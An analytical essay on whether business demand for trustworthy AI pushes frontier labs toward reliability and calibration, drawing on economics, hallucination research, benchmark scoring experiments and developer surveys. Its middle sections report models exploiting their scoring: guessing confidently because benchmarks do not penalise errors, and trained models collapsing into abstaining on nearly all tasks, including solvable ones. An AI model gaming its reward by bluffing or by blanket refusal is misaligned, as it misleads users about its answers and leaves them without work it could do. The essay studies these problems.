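# Whether customer demand for trustworthy AI pushes frontier labs toward reliability and calibration

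## The two claims and what would have to be true for each

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text even when they lack the facts to support it. Businesses and professionals who pay for these models say they want fewer made-up facts, a warning when an answer is uncertain, and sources they can look up. People make two claims about this demand. The first is that it changes what is built by frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second is that the resulting, more reliable models help people oversee AI more than they help AI work without people.

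The same improvement in reliability can make a model's work easier to check for one customer and reduce the need for checking for another, even though both wanted it. Suppose a lawyer asks a model for precedents on a disputed lease. The model returns six cases, one of which does not exist, and the lawyer has to look up all six to find out which. A logistics company uses software running on the same model to update its code overnight, unsupervised. The software calls a function that no library contains and builds forty further changes on that mistake, and in the morning somebody throws the work away. If the lab ships a version that invents things half as often, the lawyer meets fewer false cases and has more time to read the real ones, while the company's software gets through more nights without anyone needing to look.

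### The terms

The false case and the false function are both hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. A model can avoid a hallucination by answering correctly or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or writing "I don't know" instead of guessing.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence. If 80 are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a reader who trusted the stated confidence would expect 20 errors but get 35.

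Good calibration does not make a model accurate, and on its own it may not be much use. A model that gave every one of those answers 65% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader still would not know which 35 to distrust. A better model might give 95% to 60 of the answers and 20% to the other 40, and be right on 57 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. It would be just as accurate and still perfectly calibrated, but a reader who checked only the 40 doubtful answers would catch 32 of the 35 errors. If the model abstained on those 40, it would make 3 false statements instead of 35 but lose 8 right answers, so it would score lower on a test that counts only right answers. A confidence signal is a percentage like these, or any other output that indicates to a user or a program how likely an answer is to be right.

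Reliability means being right consistently, across repeated tries, rewordings and the steps of a long task. A model that answers a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday is unreliable even if its average accuracy is good. Consistency across steps matters most for agents, because their errors compound. An agent, such as the overnight software, is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Oversight is people's ability to notice, judge and correct what an AI system does.

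The split into 60 confident answers and 40 doubtful ones already illustrates most of the dispute. The lawyer uses it to decide which answers to check. A company can use the same split to let software act on the 60 confident answers and send the rest to a clerk. The company then needs fewer clerks, but three errors go through unchecked.

### The optimistic claim

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, stated the optimistic claim most plainly in a talk at Stanford in spring 2026. A student asked how a company devoted to AI safety handles the tension with making money. In the transcript that McDowell (2026) published, Amodei replied that the two conflict less than people expect. She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk averse, and that none of them is thinking "we would love for Claude to hallucinate more". She said safety and sales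 were "100% in alignment" until recently.

Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had said something similar three years earlier. In a July 2023 interview, published that September as Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, he said many of the company's early customers were enterprises that cared a lot that the model didn't do anything unpredictable or "make facts up."

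By late 2025 this had become a sales argument with some theory behind it. The journalist Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Dario Amodei thinks companies serving consumers tend to end up selling attention to advertisers, which rewards them for making products addictive. Selling to enterprises, in his view, brings a lab's incentives closer to safety. Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's sales until recently, told Kahn that many customers pick Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. She thought this shouldn't set a supplier apart, but that in AI it currently does.

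All three speakers were promoting the product, so their remarks are decent evidence of which arguments appeal to buyers but weak evidence of what buyers do. The remarks also don't compare the gain to people who check AI with the gain to AI that nobody checks, which the full optimistic claim requires. The closest thing to that comparison is a remark on medical questions in The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Amodei told the students that Claude had been right more often than her doctors about complex cases, but that she would never act on its advice without asking a licensed professional, because "the models make things up sometimes". As in the lawyer's case, a person still checks the AI's answer.

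The Amodeis have themselves described conflicts between safety and commercial incentives. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, came to worry that market incentives could undermine safety. In February 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* reported his admission that the company has trouble balancing safety against commercial pressure. In the Stanford talk, as McDowell records, Daniela Amodei described a new tension. Anthropic had withheld a new class of model that its customers "all would love to use", because it feared what the model could do in cyberattacks. The claim that the market rewards safety is therefore strongest for hallucination and unpredictability, which hurt the customer directly, and much weaker for dangers to other people, where the customer may well want the risky product sooner.

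### The opposing claim

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that reliability is what agents lack, so a lab that sells it contributes to general acceleration, meaning progress that makes AI more capable and more widely deployed without favouring human oversight.

Kahn gives an example of this, though to make a different point. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs once put an earlier Claude model in charge of the vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. Among other blunders, the model told employees to send their payments to an account that did not exist. In a chat window, that would be an irritating wrong answer, but in a shop that runs itself it means no money comes in, so fixing the error makes the unattended shop more viable.

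Anthropic's product plans give this reading some support. Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, told Kahn that the company makes versions of Claude for particular professions only if they help with a hard part of general intelligence or create "a flywheel effect" that speeds progress toward superhuman AI. Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, met the second condition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to sell shares to the public and concludes that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. An error in such a loop slows progress, so a lab with that plan has its own reason to want reliable models, regardless of what a law firm asks for.

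People made this argument before the current worry about agents, and they worked it out most fully for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has people rate a model's answers and then trains the model toward the answers they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI with human wishes. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, recounts that earlier chatbots often turned offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press. ChatGPT then became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products ever, and its success helped set off a race toward artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nielsen calls safety work like RLHF "market-supplied safety". He says it reduces some risks but also makes commercial development "far more tractable". He put it more bluntly in an earlier passage,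 quoted in *Guardrails vs goal-directedness in AI alignment*: "The net result is that practical alignment work is accelerationist."

In a 2023 essay that set off a long debate, Christiano defended work on RLHF partly by arguing that the technique mattered little commercially. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes him as writing that "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now", since training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well. Conjecture treats this as a case of a more general argument, that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon do the same work anyway. It also discusses the overhang argument, that holding back progress now leads to a sudden jump later, so advancing capabilities early avoids a surprise. Conjecture answers that the downsides in both cases are larger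 than they look, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities.

The argument that others would have done the work anyway applies only partly to hallucination. For the contribution of a single researcher or lab, it is probably stronger than it was for RLHF, because every lab has paying customers who complain about invented facts. But it doesn't show the total effect of customer pressure, because that pressure is what would make the other labs do the work. The history of ChatGPT is also a weaker precedent than it seems. The product was free, convenient and ran on a better underlying model than the public had seen, so we can't tell how much of its success came from RLHF.

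Some critics would still object even if reliability turned out to help overseers most. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power that very capable AI confers, whoever controls it, so a well-supervised system would still be dangerous in the hands of a malicious group. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, argues that labs' need to sell products casts doubt on whether their alignment methods are suited to preventing catastrophes at all. Evidence about lawyers and agents cannot settle either objection, but it can help answer a narrower question. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the idea, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002, that humanity should speed up technologies that enhance safety and hold back dangerous ones. The evidence can settle whether customer demand for reliability is an example of this or just speeds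 up everything at once.

### Four links

The optimistic claim holds only if four conditions are met: buyers want reliability, they can observe it and pay for it, labs respond by building it, and what the labs build helps overseers more than it helps agents. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

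The opposing claim relies on most of the same assumptions. If buyers do not care much about invented facts, or cannot tell which models invent fewer, then their demand neither improves oversight nor speeds up agents, and both sides have overestimated the market's effect. They disagree only about who benefits if demand does make models more reliable.

**Buyers want reliability.** The most useful surveys for testing this claim make respondents rank accuracy against price, speed and raw ability, since almost anyone will agree that false answers are bad. It also matters who responds, because the manager who signs the contract may fear a lawsuit, while the employee who uses the tool all day may prefer a model that always has an answer.

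**Buyers must be able to observe reliability and be willing to pay for it.** Hallucinations look like facts, so a buyer can run a month's trial and still misjudge a model's reliability. Experiments in which people choose between answers without knowing which is correct test whether users reward accuracy or only the appearance of it. Prices and contracts would be better evidence if they showed buyers paying more for lower measured error rates. Kahn wrote in late 2025 that most enterprises would pay extra for even a slight edge in accuracy on essential tasks, but warned that this could change as the gap between models narrows. Market share is weaker evidence because other factors affect it. Kahn attributes much of Claude's gains among businesses to its coding skill and Anthropic's partnership with Amazon. Reputation can also influence buyers, which gives labs a reason to invest in positioning.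 *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) credits the company's safety-first positioning with assuring corporate buyers that its models carry less risk.

If **labs respond** to customer demand, their models and products should show it. Successive releases would guess less when they lack an answer, and labs would add confidence signals and citations rather than remove them. But these changes wouldn't prove that demand caused them. Hallucinations may become rarer because larger models have learned more facts, which would happen even if no customer complained. Stronger evidence would be a lab giving something up, for instance by accepting a lower score on a popular test in exchange for more abstention, or business tools improving in this respect before consumer tools do.

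**The response helps overseers more than agents.** This is the hardest link to test, partly because "reliability" covers several things. *Guardrails vs goal-directedness in AI alignment* divides alignment work into putting up guardrails, such as emergency shutdown mechanisms, and making a system better at pursuing the goal it has. Reliability can involve both. An agent that stops and calls a person when its confidence drops has something like a guardrail, while an agent that gets more of its steps right is better at pursuing its goal, whatever the goal is. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch with and without confidence signals or citations, and how much longer a task agents can complete when each step fails less often. But these results are in different units, so comparing them does not show which effect is larger.

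Records of what customers do with the improvement are better evidence. In an invented example, an office receives 100 answers a week, 35 of them wrong. It checks them all and catches 30 of the errors, so five get through. A new model makes only five errors per 100 answers, so the office starts checking one answer in ten, which catches half an error a week on average. Now 4.5 errors get through, nearly as many as before, and the share that people catch has fallen from 86% to 10%. If the office also asks ten times as many questions because it likes the new model, 45 errors get through. If it had kept checking all 100 answers, it might have caught all five errors, because it would have had fewer to find and more time for each answer.

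## Theory: when buyers' wishes reach developers

A market can fail to supply quality that every buyer wants. Economists worked out the main reasons in the 1970s, in work on used cars, repairs and monopolies, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI answers. Even sincere demand for trustworthy AI can push labs toward reliability and calibration only if it reaches the people who decide what a lab builds.

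### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars, whose owners know whether they are any good but whose buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale drops. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, which makes the average quality on offer p/2. A car of that quality is worth three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

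Akerlof's account fits AI answers only in part. A lab does not know which of its model's answers are false in the way a car's owner knows that the gearbox is failing. But it does know better than its customers how often the model errs in internal tests, and it decides how much effort to spend on reducing errors in the next model. Akerlof argues that sellers have less incentive to offer good quality when buyers judge a product by a statistic for the whole group of sellers, because the returns go mainly to the group. If the partners of a law firm believe that "AI makes things up", a lab that halves its own error rate improves the reputation of AI in general and collects only part of the benefit.

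A car buyer at least discovers a lemon after a few months of driving. Economists call a product an experience good if buyers learn its quality by using it, as with wine, and a search good if they can inspect it beforehand, as with clothing. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality stays unclear even after use. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake shoes. The car brakes equally well afterward whether the old shoes were sound or faulty, so the driver can't tell from the braking whether they needed replacing.

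An AI answer can be any of these. A quotation with a working link is close to a search good, code that crashes when run is an experience good, and a summary of forty contracts that nobody will reread is a credence good. Customer pressure should therefore be strongest against errors that surface quickly, such as a citation to a court case that opposing counsel cannot find, and weakest against a plausible but wrong figure deep in a long document. Labs could respond fully to complaints and still leave the errors that people are worst at catching. In software, many errors surface quickly and agents do much of the work, so the pressure may be strong there even though people check least.

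### Sellers who watch the customer about to leave

Even buyers who judge quality perfectly may not get the quality they want. Spence (1975) analysed a monopolist that chooses both the quality and the price of its product. The price it can charge depends on the marginal customer, who is close to not buying, so it does not reflect how much quality is worth to everybody else.

Suppose a lab sells 100 subscriptions at $20 a month. Forty go to law firms, each of which would pay $10 more for a model that makes up fewer facts. Sixty go to casual users, who would pay at most $20 for the current model and $21 for the better one. The improvement is worth $460 a month to the customers and would cost the lab $200 a month. If the lab raises the price by $1, everyone stays and it takes in an extra $100, which does not cover the cost. If it raises the price by $10, the casual users leave and revenue falls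 from $2,000 to $1,200. So the lab leaves the model as it is.

The lab could fix this by selling two versions at two prices. It could charge law firms $30 for the better model, leave casual users on the old one, and earn $400 from an outlay of $200. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, show that a weaker form of the problem remains. They model digital goods, where a seller pays once to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it at no cost. The price of the best version depends on the least keen of the buyers who get it, so the seller still invests less in quality than would be best overall. Competition worsens the underinvestment in their model, although more buyers then get the undegraded product. AI doesn't match their assumptions, since running a large model costs money for every answer and several labs earn revenue side by side. But the basic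 logic favours the Amodeis' view that business customers are the better influence, because separate contracts let a lab charge more to the buyers who care most about quality.

If reliability is profitable, the profit may come from extra sales rather than higher prices. In *Price Versus Quantity*, Metrick and Zeckhauser (1999) found that the better producers of mutual funds and cars sold more units than their rivals at no higher price. Two labs that charge the same could therefore still be competing on reliability, with the more reliable one gaining extra customers.

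### Warranties, audits and reputation

Akerlof lists institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. AI buyers have some of them.

A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Labs' standard terms generally do not promise that answers are true, and the indemnities they offer business customers have mainly covered copyright claims. A warranty on truth would be hard to write. Customers who got money back for every false statement would have less reason to check answers or supply good documents, and they would argue with the lab over whether the model or the prompt caused the mistake. Someone would also have to notice the error before the customer could claim, which is the same problem that credence goods pose.

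Audits are easier to find, since independent testers publish hallucination rates for the leading models. But an audit covers only the tester's questions and the version tested, and it gives an average. It can help a firm choose a supplier, but the lawyer still has to look up the same six cases. A citation comes closer to auditing a single answer, if the reader takes the time to follow it.

Reputation works through what Akerlof calls retaliation, in which customers who feel let down by a brand buy less of it. He points to chain restaurants on American highways, which do well because travellers do not know the local places. Labs resemble these chains in that one model serves many customers and its blunders become public. But customers can retaliate only against errors they discover. Nobody licenses a model as states license lawyers, so the nearest substitute is a licensed professional who approves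 the model's answer, like the doctor Daniela Amodei said she would still consult.

Buyers who cannot judge a product's quality themselves often rely on a public statistic. For AI models, that statistic is the benchmark score, the share of a standard set of test questions that a model gets right. Leaderboards rank models by this score. It could solve Akerlof's problem if it measured what buyers want.

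### Why models invent facts in the first place

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards hallucination. The article grew out of a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in attributing hallucination to how the whole field scores models. That interest doesn't affect their mathematics, but it might explain why they emphasise benchmarks over labs' own choices.

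The article first explains where hallucinations come from. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage tends to produce errors even if the text contains none. Their proof links writing to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter by looking up the probability it gives to a statement and accepting the statement if the probability exceeds a cutoff. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would make a good sorter, so a bad sorter must generate many of them:

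error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates.

Sorting is easy where the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, and hopeless where they don't. A person's name, for example, gives no clue to their birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, the researchers show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday facts from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text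 never gave. The proof, in the article's supplement, treats those missing dates as if they were chosen at random after training, since the model has learned nothing about them.

With s for the share of once-only facts and N for the number of training examples, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples and s at 20%, this gives 18.9% for birthdays, minus δ. With a million examples it gives only 7.7%, so the rule of thumb holds only with a lot of data. Nobody can raise the bound by much, because the supplement describes a simple program whose error rate is about s. The program memorises every fact it has seen and otherwise guesses at random, as often as the training text would have given an answer.

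A model can avoid hallucinating if the last term, δ, is large. For example, a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but its δ would be large because its output would look nothing like its training text. The theorem therefore shows only that a model cannot both imitate its training text closely and avoid inventing facts of this kind. Calibration here concerns how the model spreads probability over whole texts. It differs from calibration of stated confidence, which a model can have without hallucinating.

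The bound also doesn't cover the lawyer's missing case. Published works tend to be mentioned in many other texts, so few references should be facts that appear only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They similarly attribute miscounted letters to how models work, since models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

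### Why guessing wins

Later training could teach a model to abstain on questions it cannot answer, and to some extent it does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that this training falls short because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. In the paper's example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining guarantees zero.

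Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. Nine gave no real credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for example, an influential test of software repair, gives a broken patch and an admission of doubt the same score. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, the grader would probably give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some invented facts a 5 or 6.

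The proposed remedy goes back at least to the 1970s, and some school exams use it. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds t = L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention scores 0. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, so it scores 60 − 40L. Model B gets 56 right and 14 wrong and abstains on 30, so it scores 56 − 14L.

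| Penalty L | Threshold t | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 42 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 14 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −70 |

A is more accurate, but B scores higher once the penalty L exceeds 4/26, or about 0.15. If the models know the same things and differ only in B's caution, then A got 4 right and 26 wrong on the 30 questions that B skipped. That is a success rate of 13%, the threshold that corresponds to a penalty of 0.15. Few lawyers would think a false precedent harms them less than a sixth as much as a real one helps, but someone brainstorming shop names might think that of a bad suggestion, and so might a programmer whose automatic tests catch bad code with almost no effort. At a penalty of 9, both models do worse than one that never answers, so a hospital with stakes like that should use neither without checking the answers.

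OpenAI's post describes a real pair of models much like this one. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy, so accuracy scores cannot be the only thing that guides a lab.

### The open-rubric experiment

A model cannot adjust its caution to a penalty that is hidden. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. The researchers also want the main benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because they doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh all the scores that reward guessing.

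An experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage labs to adopt a cure for hallucination, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the cure, which was deliberately simple, the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

On ordinary questions that did not mention scoring, the intervention removed many errors but lowered every model's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report scores at penalties of 0 and 1, and subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The last column shows how large the penalty for an error must be, measured in right answers, for the intervention to be worthwhile.

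| Model | Right, without → with cure | Wrong, without → with cure | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.30 |

A lab that considered only accuracy would reject the fix in all four cases, but a customer would want it in nearly all of them if an error hurt them at least half as much as a right answer helped them.

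The researchers then stated the rule in each question, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and the cure now raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, in all cases but one, but they did not abstain enough. Without the cure, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

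When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model has no reason to abstain, so the researchers replaced the cure with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points therefore comes from having a second try, not from the cure. The cautious models gained more from the instruction to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 37% to 46% correct without any cure, which suggests that ordinary accuracy scores understate how many questions a cautious model can answer correctly.

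The experiment shows that changing the scoring reverses which version of a model looks better, but not that labs would then train their models differently, since no lab trained anything. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between choosing which model to release and training it. New scoring rules directly affect the choice, but they affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training material.

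### Is hallucination built in?

Some researchers think no scoring rule can end hallucination, because the limits of computation make some of it unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs. One lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the right answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. Every model is then wrong somewhere. Another proof uses the fact that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running (the halting problem). A model that answers all such questions must therefore get infinitely many wrong.

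These proofs apply to models that have to answer. In the halting proof, the model may output only yes or no. If it could also abstain, it could answer only the cases it can settle and never state a falsehood. OpenAI makes the same argument in its post. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing reveals incompleteness. It does, but a buyer may prefer an incomplete tool to one that states falsehoods. The first proof also relies on facts chosen to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that the facts in a lease dispute behave like that. The paper's argument that learning arbitrary facts takes an enormous number of examples is more relevant to practice, and it fits well with the once-only bound. The paper also lists scoring that rewards confident invention among the causes of hallucination.

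In practice, rewards for abstaining can also teach a model to abstain from everything. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a reward that they varied. With that reward at 0.3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 65%. The larger model, Qwen, cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. The smaller one, Granite, had been right 47% of the time but stopped answering altogether. At that accuracy, a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones earns more by always abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

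*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports a similar collapse on programming tasks. A model received a reward of 1 for code that passed the tests, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for failing. It should have attempted any task it had more than a one in ten chance of solving, but it learned to abstain on 97.5% of all tasks. Its hallucination rate was 1%, and it solved 1.5% of the tasks.

Penalizing errors is useful only if a model has some idea of when it is right. The four frontier models in the open-rubric experiment evidently do, since they abstained more when the penalty was higher. But a buyer can't judge reliability well from a low hallucination rate alone, and also needs to know how many questions the model still answers correctly.

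### Could customers' own tests replace the leaderboards?

A business can test models itself instead of relying on a leaderboard. A bank, for example, can collect questions its staff have already answered, try several models on them, and set the penalty for wrong answers according to what mistakes cost it. If enough large customers did this, public scores would matter less, and labs would have a commercial reason to make models that abstain sensibly. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much leaderboards influence development compared with such customers. They infer the leaderboards' influence from how widely labs publish the scores and how developers use them. As a sign of change, they cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

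Private tests are expensive to do well. A firm needs about 1,100 questions per model, all with known answers, to distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 2% with ordinary statistical confidence. On 100 questions, it would expect four errors against two, a difference that could easily be luck. A firm that pays for a proper test has little reason to publish it, so the next firm has to pay for its own. Many firms will probably count the share of tasks completed, the same scoring rule that made Model A look better than Model B.

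The results may also never reach the lab in a usable form. When a customer switches supplier, the lab can tell that something was wrong, but not whether it was false answers, price or speed. Large customers give a lab much more information when they share the questions its model answered badly, but they may be reluctant to do so if the questions contain confidential material.

Customers can meanwhile put the penalty in their own instructions. The open-rubric experiment in effect tested this, because it also scored the models without the cure. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, GPT-5's score at that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for the other two. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify such a threshold. A company that builds a product on one of these models could set the penalty once for all its users, although it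 would first have to decide how much an error harms them.

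## Surveys: what business and professional buyers say they want

Surveys can easily ask about the first of the four links, that buyers want reliability, but few of their questions separate the different things buyers may mean by "trustworthy." The lawyer with the lease dispute, for example, may want fewer false cases, a mark against the cases the model is unsure of, or a link to every judgment so that somebody can read it. A lab can reduce false cases by training a more knowledgeable model. Marking uncertain cases requires abstention or honest confidence signals, and linking to judgments requires grounding, which means tying an answer to supplied or retrieved documents so that a reader can check it against them.

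### Managers

The consulting firm McKinsey (2025) surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations in June and July 2025. According to IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade-press summary, 51% reported at least one bad consequence of using AI, 30% reported problems with inaccuracy, and 10% reported problems with cybersecurity.

The 30% figure reflects only errors that somebody noticed. An organisation whose staff never reread their AI summaries could truthfully report no trouble, which is the credence-good problem again. The figure is good evidence that errors hurt many buyers, but it doesn't measure how many errors there were.

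*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's next survey, which covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. The published results give no new figure for harm from inaccuracy, but they include inaccuracy in a list of risks that organisations are working to reduce. The researchers compare 92 "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and say it has brought significant value, with 1,429 other respondents. In each group, no more than 56% reported working on any one risk on the list, so at least 44% did not report working on inaccuracy.

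A company can reduce the harm from false answers by adding a reviewer, banning AI from certain tasks or switching models, and only switching models loses a lab any sales. The differences that Tinkoff and colleagues single out concern other risks. High performers were much more likely to be working to stop hackers from using AI to exploit software flaws, and to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. The second is a natural concern for a company that lets AI act by itself.

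McKinsey's respondents are closer to budget decisions than most survey respondents. Of the 1,490 who described their own use of AI at work, 1,078 (72%) were executives or senior managers. About one respondent in five said that operating costs had actually limited their organisation's use of AI, rather than just being a concern. But McKinsey did not report whether those organisations would have accepted more errors to cut costs, or paid more to reduce errors. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

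### Developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a much larger annual survey of the people who use the tools. More than 49,000 took part in 2025, and Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summed up the result as rising use and falling trust. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly. The most common complaint, from 66%, was that solutions are "almost right, but not quite".

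That complaint fits two of the wishes equally well. Code that is almost right wastes time because it looks finished, so a developer would benefit both from fewer such errors and from a warning about which lines to doubt. The survey response doesn't show which the developer would prefer.

The same survey's findings on worries about agents have a different weakness. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 87% worried about the accuracy of agents' output and 81% about security and privacy, while more than half said cost kept them from using some AI tools. Because most respondents reported each of these concerns, we can learn little from their answers about what they would give up to get accuracy.

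Stack Overflow's survey (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. It replaced the earlier choice between trust and distrust with a question about how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, which 14,304 answered.

| Trust in AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
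| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reports that 87% of respondents have some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Most of that increase could come from the new answer options. A developer who distrusts AI code but runs it through tests could have ticked "distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify it" in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, since ADTmag's article gives both 29% and 33%.

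Still, the new wording is more useful for learning what people want. Nearly half the respondents said their trust depends on being able to check AI's work, while 7% would trust AI with important decisions. If these developers mean what they say, a model that shows its work would please more of them than one that is slightly more accurate but harder to inspect.

People's use of AI agents has grown faster than their trust in them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April 2026 poll used agents at work daily, compared with 14% in the 2025 survey. Either the worry about accuracy faded within months, perhaps because the agents improved, or it had never held many people back. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports on another short poll, in which lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, named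 by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. People who trust AI may use it more, or heavy use may make them less wary, and a single poll can't distinguish these explanations.

### The demand for sources

The 2026 survey's question about cited sources provides the clearest support for any one of the three wishes. Of 13,945 respondents, 52% called them very important, 27% important and 14% somewhat important. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) claims on this basis that trusting AI output "requires source attribution (93%)". That is too strong, because the 93% includes the 14% who called sources only somewhat important. The 52% is a safer measure of serious demand.

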